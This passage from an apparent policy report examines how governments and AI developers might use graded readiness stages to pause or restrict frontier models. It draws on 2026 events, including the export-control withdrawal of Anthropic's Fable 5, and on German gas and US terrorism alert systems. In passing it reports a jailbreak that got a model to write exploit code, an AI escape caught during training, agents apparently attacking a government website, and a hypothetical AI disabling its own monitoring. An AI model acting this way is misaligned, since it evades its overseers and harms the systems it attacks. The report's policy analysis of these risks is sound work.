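After the summer's incidents, both companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. The power to block training would close the largest gap in his company's June framework, because it could cover a prototype that the developer never intends to sell. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This standing rule would apply without an emergency and would give evaluators time to find problems before they spread into a new generation of models.

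Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. The size thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt small developers, which partly answers the charge, but a rival just above them would still find the costs harder to bear than Anthropic would.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The proposal resembles a series of readiness stages triggered by AI capability, but it creates no emergency power because it relies on agreement between companies. In an earlier policy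 statement, OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to press for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then

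perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while its models grew more capable, by using the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. A combination of measures, including performance on long tasks and hacking tests,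 would be harder to game but also harder to agree on.

### How far companies can police themselves

A developer can act sooner and more precisely than any official. Only OpenAI could have spotted the September escape within 15 minutes, and only its staff could have ended one training run without stopping the others. A company can also act on a suspicion that would not satisfy a court, as OpenAI did with Astra.

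But the company that would pay for a pause also decides whether its trigger for pausing has been met. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause would cost $100 million and avert $10 billion of harm if the threat is real. Pausing is worthwhile for society if the probability of a real threat times the harm exceeds the cost (*p* × *H* > *C*), which here means a probability above 1%. If the company would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, pausing would save it at most $2 billion, so its break-even probability is 5%. Between 1% and 5%, a company that considered only its own interests would continue when it should pause.

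Competition widens the gap between what a company loses by pausing and what society loses, because a customer who moves to a rival is a loss to the company but hardly one to society. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, then in the lead, should respond by holding back its own next large models, though nothing obliged it to. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman has called for common industry standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Shared rules would reduce what each company loses by pausing, provided someone checks that all of them comply.

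### Assessors inside the companies

Both developers have begun to let outsiders do some of this checking. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which investigates how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

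TechSpot reports that in September, Transluce said agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that the agents had affected the site. An assessor with access to internal logs could determine whose agents they were much more quickly than outsiders could.

Embedded assessors could help most with the decision to restart. For example, an assessor from METR could have tested the repaired filter in late September, before OpenAI resumed training, and reported whether the company had met its own conditions. Assessors could also compare a company's private alerts with its public statements, which would make it harder for the company to reinterpret a threshold when stopping became expensive.

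The comparison with bank examiners is generous, however, because METR's staff can only advise and publish, while an examiner works for a regulator that can restrict a bank's business. Their access also depends on an agreement with the company they are assessing, which is why Amodei's proposal to require evaluators by law matters. Delayed publication is a poor safeguard in an incident that lasts hours. A readiness scheme could make better use of assessors by requiring them to tell a named official the same day if an assumption in a safety case fails, whatever their agreement says about publication.

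## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw models without a new statute or a declared emergency. An assessor inside a company can advise and publish, but only a government can force the company to withdraw a model. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the arrangement that has developed since as a de facto licensing system for AI models. In October, he wrote that it was still unclear which models the system covered, who had access to its rules and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

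### The voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials wanted to see such models before other people did. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, Trump gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

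- a classified test of models' hacking ability, after which the director of the National Security Agency would decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models";
- a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help to choose.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

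This resembles a low readiness stage, since officials would examine a model before anyone had been harmed. But the order does not specify what happens if a model does alarmingly well in the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other gaps: developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

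### Three days from release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

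The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the jailbreak exposed minor flaws that were already known.

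At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and imposed the requirement "until further notice". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

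Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not cite a specific incident or give evidence for the risk.

Anthropic later repeated the Amazon researchers' work on other models. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If an attacker who lost Fable could switch to an older model, withdrawing Fable averted very little harm, so the break-even probability was high.

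The government's best argument is that a bypass found within three days of launch suggested worse ones might follow. Anthropic itself expects someone eventually to find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. This risk could justify a halt of a few days while engineers checked, but it is a weaker justification for 18 days, especially when comparable models stayed on sale.

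### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had used export controls to govern access to an AI model before.

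Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal authorities in the letter. The first is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Lutnick's order was much broader than the regulation because it covered foreigners of every nationality.

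The central legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

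The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules exclude finished programs from their definition of a release, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

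A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so judges may never rule on the challenge. The order still worked, because Anthropic faced immediate criminal penalties and could not wait for a ruling.

Even if the order was lawful, export law is a poor tool for responding to loss of control, because it governs who may receive a technology and not whether a system may run. Anthropic could have complied while its American staff kept using both models in American data centres. An AI system that disabled its own monitoring on a server in Virginia might not have exported anything.

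### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, four members of Congress (two Republicans and two Democrats, including Ted Lieu) sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical evaluations the decision was based on, whether models still on sale had the same capability, what criteria would end the licence requirement and who would decide.

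On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and address them proactively;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, for future models as well as these two;
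- tell the government about any malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. The government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

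The eventual fix was therefore far narrower than the order. If officials and developers had agreed on intermediate measures beforehand, the government could have asked Anthropic on the first evening to send all cybersecurity requests to the older model, a change most users would barely have noticed.

The next table compares the June order with the five parts of a complete readiness stage.

| Part | What happened in June |
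|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of one jailbreak, with no published threshold |
| Deciding authority | The Commerce Secretary |
| Permitted measures | A licence requirement for foreigners, which in practice removed both models for everyone |
| Time limit and review | None |
| Step-down | Private talks, a new safeguard and promises about future models |

The government had a power it could use quickly and a named official to use it, but almost everything else was improvised. The promises about future models have no known end date, so the agreement could outlast the danger that prompted it.

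Anthropic has since proposed one of the missing parts, a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale uses four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A published scale would give officials a trigger for each response, although it would measure only misuse by people, not loss of control.

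### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government next intervened without issuing an order. Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

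OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation. OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from many users, including people who defend computer systems. The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

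As a containment measure, this was better designed than the order to Anthropic. It limited the number of users, lasted 12 days and did not take away a service that people already relied on. But the government named no legal authority and published no criteria for who could be among the first customers. The review also did not cover OpenAI's own experiments, so it could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

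*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), also by Conner, argues that the June order acted as an implicit threat behind later requests. Lutnick's wording supports this. Four weeks after the president disclaimed any preclearance requirement, Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

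### What the government has not published

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the administration would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed very little. In November the White House declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

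The government has also published neither the evidence for the June order nor criteria for imposing or lifting another one. Journalists obtained both of Lutnick's letters. CAISI could have supplied some of the missing technical evidence, but it has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*).

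Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* sensibly suggests that technical details may stay classified but the criteria that expose a company to restriction should be public. A developer could then prepare for a stage without knowing every question in the test.

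### Other federal powers and what unlocks them

Export controls required only a letter. Three older laws reach further into computing and networks, and each has a different condition for its use.

| Law | What unlocks it | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president considers an action "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Contracts, materials, services and facilities, probably including computing power |
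| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | Transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest |
| Communications Act, section 706, on radio | The president proclaims war, a threat of war, "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency" | Radio stations and other transmitting devices |
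| Communications Act, section 706, on wires | The president proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States" | Facilities for wire communication, probably including internet cables |

The Defense Production Act is the easiest of these to use because it requires no declared emergency. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate scarce resources. The government could use it to reserve chips for testing a dangerous model or for defending hospitals against one. Using it to shut a model down would be much harder to justify, because the law was written to get things made. President Biden put it to a better use in a 2023 order that made developers report on their largest training runs. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, which removed a source of information that a low readiness stage would need.

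IEEPA is suited to foreign threats. A model that escaped from its developer in California would be a threat of domestic origin, so a president would have to emphasise some foreign element, such as foreign users or copies on servers abroad. According to the Harvard essay, an existing emergency declaration covers foreign adversaries' exploitation of communications technology, but that declaration concerns imports. Congress has also barred the use of IEEPA to control "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

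Under Section 706, the president could close mobile phone masts after a disaster, but could close the cables that connect data centres only if there were war or the threat of it. An AI agent spreading between data centres would mostly travel by cable. The president could truthfully proclaim a threat of war if a hostile state were behind the agent. It is also uncertain whether a data centre itself is a facility for wire communication.

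These conditions form a rough ladder that nobody designed for AI. Each step depends on foreigners, defence needs or war rather than on how dangerous an AI system is. The conditions are weakest at covering a domestic system that acts by itself, which is the case that readiness stages are mainly for. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover part of this case.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

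Before the June order, the government and Anthropic were in a dispute over military use of the company's models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that the Atlantic Council says is usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

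The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models made the company a security risk. A commander who relies on a model would not want the supplier to be able to change how the model behaves. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing the company for speaking about the limits it wanted.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

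The dispute makes the June order look more suspicious, but it does not prove that the order was retaliation too. Rozenshtein reports that Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, celebrated the export controls as vindication, and that the government had no plans to impose them on comparable models. But two weeks later the White House restricted OpenAI's next model, even though OpenAI had signed a contract for classified military work. The government threatened Anthropic with prosecution but only sent OpenAI a request, which could be because of a grudge or because Fable was already on sale.

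The appeals ruling also complicates readiness schemes in general. A developer that can throttle or shut down its models can influence them after a customer comes to depend on them. If the Pentagon treats that ability as a security risk, a company that builds a good shutdown mechanism could lose military contracts because of it. One solution would be to give the armed forces a separate copy of the model and control over its shutdown switch, with the developer's safety staff on call to advise.

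The first ruling described above came about five months after the March designation, while the withdrawal of Fable lasted 18 days. An executive branch could deliberately hurt a company with an order and lift it before any judge had ruled on whether it was lawful.

### Restraint or routine

Conner gives two examples of how officials could abuse secret control over releases. They could treat one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and give it a new model before an election while its rival waited. Or a president could hold back one developer's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Published stages would not make either abuse impossible, but journalists and courts would have a rule to compare the decision against.

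The opposing worry is that stages would make intervention too easy. A shutdown that requires a dramatic order is politically costly, whereas an official can declare "stage one" on an ordinary Tuesday. Suppose, for illustration, that each covered model triggers a 30-day review and that three developers each release four such models a year at even intervals:

3 × 4 × 30 = 360 days.

The lowest stage would be in force almost all year. Developers would come to see approval as compulsory, and the public would stop noticing the stage. People have suspected governments of raising terrorism alerts for political reasons, and an AI alert just before a rival's product launch would invite the same suspicion.

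The events of 2026 weaken this objection because intervention became routine without any published stages. The government went from disavowing preclearance to approving individual releases in about five weeks. Secrecy did not keep the power exceptional, and it probably made the change easier because critics had no promise to hold officials to.

Whether stages restrain officials would depend on the conditions attached to them. The Atlantic Council proposes three conditions for emergency orders against widely used models: a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, notice to congressional committees within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewal. The government could have met the last two easily in June. Requiring ongoing harm is sensible for a full shutdown but too strict for a short, reversible step such as sending risky requests to an older model.

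The same proposal would separate evaluation from enforcement. CAISI would examine models, and the Commerce Department's export office could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. This is a good safeguard if CAISI is free to reach unwelcome conclusions, but that is doubtful while it has no permanent director and may be reporting informally to the White House. To keep companies reporting to CAISI, Congress could require independent evidence before any restriction, so that a company's own report could trigger only preparation, such as a shutdown drill.

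Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime for model weights should protect free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Conner wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to apply no matter which legal authority an administration uses. That last condition is essential because officials could otherwise bypass the published stages whenever they were inconvenient by sending a private export letter. Congress would have to prohibit officials from using other powers to withdraw a public model unless the conditions of the relevant stage had been met.

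## How graded alerts have worked elsewhere: German gas supply and US terrorism warnings

The evidence from AI is too recent to show whether published stages restrain officials or make intervention routine, but two other alert systems have longer records. Germany's three-level plan for gas shortages has been in operation since 2022, and the United States used five colours to grade the danger of terrorism from 2002 to 2011. The German plan gave specific jobs to specific companies and officials, while the US government mostly used its colours to ask the public to be vigilant. Both governments found it hard to lower the alert level after raising it.

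### The three German levels

*Regulation (EU) 2017/1938* (2017) defines three crisis levels for gas, and each EU member state writes its own plan around them. Germany's plan is the *Notfallplan Erdgas für die Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), from the economy ministry (then abbreviated BMWK).

| Level | Condition | Who declares it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Reliable information that an event may seriously worsen supply | The economy ministry, by press statement | A crisis team meets, gas companies report to it, and companies respond with ordinary market measures |
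| Alert | Supply has seriously worsened, but the market can still cope | The economy ministry, by press statement | Market measures only, with closer reporting |
| Emergency | Market measures are no longer enough | The whole federal government, by a published regulation | The state can order gas out of storage, make users switch fuel and cut customers off |

Market measures include buying gas elsewhere, drawing on storage and interrupting supply to customers whose contracts permit it. Rationing could begin only at the emergency level. The network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, would then decide who received gas, giving priority to households and other protected customers such as hospitals. In a paper dated 30 March 2022, the Bundesnetzagentur (2022) warned that at that point it could hardly avoid damage and could only try to limit it.

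The emergency level has the strictest limits on its use. The government must set an end date when it declares an emergency, and must lift it if both chambers demand it. Emergency regulations last at most six months, and extending them requires the consent of the Bundesrat (the chamber that represents the states). The early warning and alert levels have no expiry date, but the ministry is supposed to end them when the indicators that justified them are gone.

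Two other rules would suit AI. Officials can skip levels, so in a sudden crisis they do not have to declare an early warning first. The EU's template in *Regulation (EU) 2017/1938* also requires a plan to state, for each market measure used in an emergency, who carries it out, by what procedure, and how much it should help. An AI plan that met this standard would have to estimate how much disconnecting a cloud region would slow an incident.

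### Early warning and alert in 2022

Germany declared its first early warning on 30 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had said it would accept only roubles for its gas. There was no shortage yet, as the BMWK (2022) stressed, but gas storage was only about a quarter full.

Russia cut its deliveries from 14 June. According to Clean Energy Wire, the Nord Stream 1 pipeline was running at 40% of capacity and storage was 58% full, which put the target of 90% by December in doubt. The ministry declared an alert on 23 June, 85 days after the early warning and nine days after the cuts began.

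The alert created a few specific duties. Trading Hub Europe, the company that balances the German gas market, had to prepare daily assessments with the pipeline operators and join the crisis team (Trading Hub Europe, *Balancing group managers*). The day before the alert, the industry association BDEW (2022) had finished a guide suggesting that companies use the three levels as a cue for when to act.

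Some preparation for rationing came late. The regulator and Trading Hub Europe did not introduce a digital platform for managing gas shortages until autumn 2022. If Russia had stopped all deliveries in April, the regulator would have had to ration gas without it. An early warning gives people a reason to prepare, but it cannot replace tools that take months to build. For AI, one such tool would be a register of the critical services that rely on each model.

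### Why the alert was costly to declare

In May 2022 the German parliament amended the energy security law to let gas suppliers pass the cost of replacing lost Russian gas on to customers, but only during an alert or an emergency and only if the regulator agreed (DW, *Germany enters phase 2 of emergency gas plan*, 2022). Importers that lost Russian gas had to replace it at much higher prices while still supplying customers under older, cheaper contracts.

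The ministry therefore had to consider more than the gas supply when it chose a level. Raising it could suddenly increase household bills, while delaying could leave importers close to collapse. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, declared the alert without letting utilities pass on their costs. Hansen and Steitz (2022), in *Germany triggers gas alarm stage, accuses Russia of 'economic attack'*, called the declaration largely symbolic.

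Requiring a second decision was useful because it let the minister warn people without immediately raising their prices. The warning still had a downside, because companies and households knew that increases were legally one step closer. There is no evidence that concern about price increases caused the nine-day delay, but a minister who faced an automatic increase would have had a strong reason to wait. Officials would have a similar reason to delay declaring an AI stage if doing so automatically let customers cancel their contracts with a developer.

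A German draft law of November 2026 would require certain coal and oil power plants to stock enough fuel to run at full output, for 30 days if they burn coal and ten if they burn oil. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Deutschland geht das Gas aus*, the plants would start replacing gas-fired electricity only if the government declared an alert or an emergency. This design is good in one respect, because owners would have fuel ready before the plants had to run. But a minister who wanted to use these plants to save gas would have to admit publicly that the situation had worsened.

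### The trusteeship of Gazprom Germania

The German government took its strongest step of spring 2022 while the plan was at its lowest level. Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of Russia's state-controlled gas company, traded gas in Germany and controlled important storage sites, including Rehden, the largest in western Europe. Greenpeace (2024) notes that Gazprom had not filled its German storage as usual before the previous winter.

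At the end of March, Gazprom handed the subsidiary to an obscure buyer, who ordered its liquidation without the approval that German law required. On 4 April, five days after the early warning, Habeck made the Bundesnetzagentur the company's trustee until 30 September. The regulator took over the shareholders' voting rights and could dismiss managers. Habeck used foreign trade law, so he did not need to declare an alert or an emergency. The state later nationalised the company, and taz's *Halb leere Speicher* (2026) confirms that it is still state-owned, under the name Sefe.

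The early warning ruled out rationing but did not limit the state's powers under other laws, so a German business that watched only the gas alert level would have wrongly concluded that the state was not intervening. The US government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 followed the same pattern. The German order was easier to defend, though, because the minister gave a public reason, named who would run the company and set an end date.

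An AI scheme should not ban all use of other laws before a stage permits it, because Germany might have lost control of its largest gas storage site if it had waited for an emergency. The scheme should instead require officials to publish the reason and end date of any order they make under those laws.

### Prices, weather and the levels

Germany got through the winter of 2022–23 without rationing. The ministry credits many measures, including storage targets, new terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), more imports from Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, and temporary rules on saving energy. Most of these rested on separate laws and did not depend on which level of the gas plan was in force.

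Prices probably did more than any declaration to reduce demand. *Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis* (Ruhnau, Stiewe and colleagues, 2023) used a regression model to remove the effects of temperature, season and trend, and found that consumption in the second half of 2022 was 23% lower than expected. Industry started to cut back in September 2021, when prices were already rising and six months before the early warning. Households saved substantially only from March 2022, the month of the early warning, but the war and its news coverage had begun in late February, so the timing does not show that the warning caused their savings.

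Later figures also suggest that the level itself had little influence. According to Hansen (2026), in *Netzagentur*, Germany used 864 terawatt-hours of gas in 2025, almost 13.5% less than the average for 2018 to 2021. The ministry lowered the level halfway through 2025, but that year's consumption was only 2.2% higher than in 2024.

The winter of 2022–23 was fairly mild. A colder one could easily have changed the result and might have tested the rationing plan. The regulator calculated that Germany would use an extra 2 TWh of gas in a week two degrees Celsius colder than the average of the previous four years. Over a whole winter, the increase would be about 44 TWh, or 18% of the country's storage capacity.

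The levels helped in smaller ways by bringing officials and companies into one crisis team, requiring regular information from them and giving the industry a common signal. Those are the main purposes of a low readiness stage. But Germany has never declared the emergency level, so nobody knows how well the regulator would ration gas.

### Three years on alert

The alert stayed in force for 1,104 days, until the ministry returned to early warning on 1 July 2025. In December 2022, Bundesnetzagentur's *Lagebericht Gasversorgung* (2022) described supply as stable, although still tense. Clean Energy Wire reported that BDEW expected the downgrade to have no direct effect on the market, because measures such as the expanded use of coal plants had ended in 2024. The alert therefore had little practical effect for at least its last six months.

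Storage levels alone do not explain the ministry's choices.

| Date | German storage | Level of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2022 | About 25% | Early warning declared |
| 23 June 2022 | 58% | Alert declared |
| 1 July 2025 | About 50% | Lowered to early warning |
| 13 February 2026 | Just under 25% | Early warning |
| 27 November 2026 | 54.5% | Early warning |

The February figure comes from Stuttgarter Zeitung's *„Geheimsitzung“ zu Gasspeichern im Bundestag* (2026), which describes it as a record low for the time of year. Companies normally fill storage in summer and empty it in winter, so the season matters. The last row comes from *Gasspeicher Deutschland* (2026). MeteoWeb's *Le riserve di gas in Germania scendono sotto il 50%* (2026) reports that the storage level had fallen to 49.22% by 3 December 2026, the lowest on record for that date.

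In 2022 the regulator created indicators that rate the supply as stable, tense or critical. In the 2023 plan, storage is critical if it falls below a path leading to 40% on 1 February. Forty per cent of Germany's 247.4 TWh capacity is about 99 TWh, and on 3 December storage held 121.7 TWh. To stay at or above 40%, Germany could take out no more than

(121.7 − 99.0) ÷ 60 days ≈ 0.38 TWh a day.

Germany had withdrawn about 0.89 TWh a day since 28 October, so by that standard storage was very probably critical. But the ministry did not have to declare an alert, because the plan rules out automatic triggers and requires officials to weigh the whole situation.

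They have reasonable arguments for waiting. Germany can now import LNG through its own terminals, which it could not do in June 2022, and the regulator's head, Klaus Müller, no longer considers the storage targets essential. A fixed threshold from 2022 might now cause a false alarm. In August the ministry also warned that hasty state purchases could raise prices and weaken the market's own preparations (Şimşek 2026, *German government seeks to calm gas storage worries*).

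The storage operators' association disagrees. ZDFheute's *Gasspeicher-Betreiber warnen vor Engpässen bei extremer Kälte* (2026) reports the association's estimate that in a winter as cold as that of 2010, Germany could be short of up to 6.6 TWh of gas a month, about a day and a half of winter consumption. The association expects no shortage in normal weather, and its members earn money from storage. The published indicators at least let outsiders ask the minister why a critical reading does not justify an alert. Developers and governments could publish AI indicators in the same way while leaving the decision to a named official.

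Germany has also not fully stepped down, and as of late November 2026 it had spent nearly four years and eight months at early warning or above. When a level never ends, companies can no longer take it as a sign that something has changed. Officials facing a new danger then have to either raise the level to an alert, with all its political drawbacks, or rely on ordinary press releases.

### Five colours and little to do

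The US system had even less structure. The George W. Bush administration introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. Its levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). From 2003 the Secretary of Homeland Security set the colour in consultation with other senior officials.

Federal agencies had protective measures linked to each colour, such as restricting access to buildings at higher levels, but the public received much vaguer instructions. In August 2009, when the country was at yellow and all flights were at orange, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) advised everyone to prepare an emergency kit, stay vigilant and report suspicious items. This advice was sensible at any alert level, so a change of colour gave ordinary people almost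 nothing new to do.

Narrower alerts were more useful. In August 2004 the department raised the level to orange for financial institutions in New York, New Jersey and Washington, and named particular buildings, so guards and police there knew whom the warning concerned. It lowered the level again in November. Under a national orange alert, cities could have to pay for extra police without knowing what to protect.

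The government never lowered the national level to green or blue, so yellow became the default, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* observed. After police discovered a plot against transatlantic flights in August 2006, the department briefly raised the aviation level to red for flights from Britain and then settled on orange. Aviation stayed at orange for about four years and eight months, until the system ended in April 2011. An official who lowers a level will be blamed if an attack soon follows, but will get little credit for ending an unnecessary alert.

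### The 2009 review

In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, President Obama's Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered a 60-day review of the terrorism warning system. Former FBI and CIA director William Webster and Frances Townsend, who had been Bush's homeland security adviser, led a bipartisan task force of 17 members. According to the Associated Press (2009), this balance was partly meant to protect the government from criticism if it changed the system.

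Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* quotes the task force as finding "indifference" at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. This is the strongest official evidence of alert fatigue in the American system, but it is a panel's judgement and does not prove that people would have ignored a specific warning about their own city.

The task force's members disagreed about whether to keep the colours. They agreed unanimously that the system would need reform if it were kept, The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* reported. If the colours stayed, the task force wanted three levels instead of five. cubgovpubs' *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) presents this as a way to make them clearer to the public.

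Its administrative findings matter more for AI. The system had no staff dedicated to managing it in a crisis, according to Security Debrief. The task force asked for criteria for changing the alert level and procedures for applying them to new information and for consulting the White House. The system still lacked these basics after seven years, which suggests that its designers had put more effort into the colours than into how officials would choose between them.

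### Approval ratings and the 2004 election

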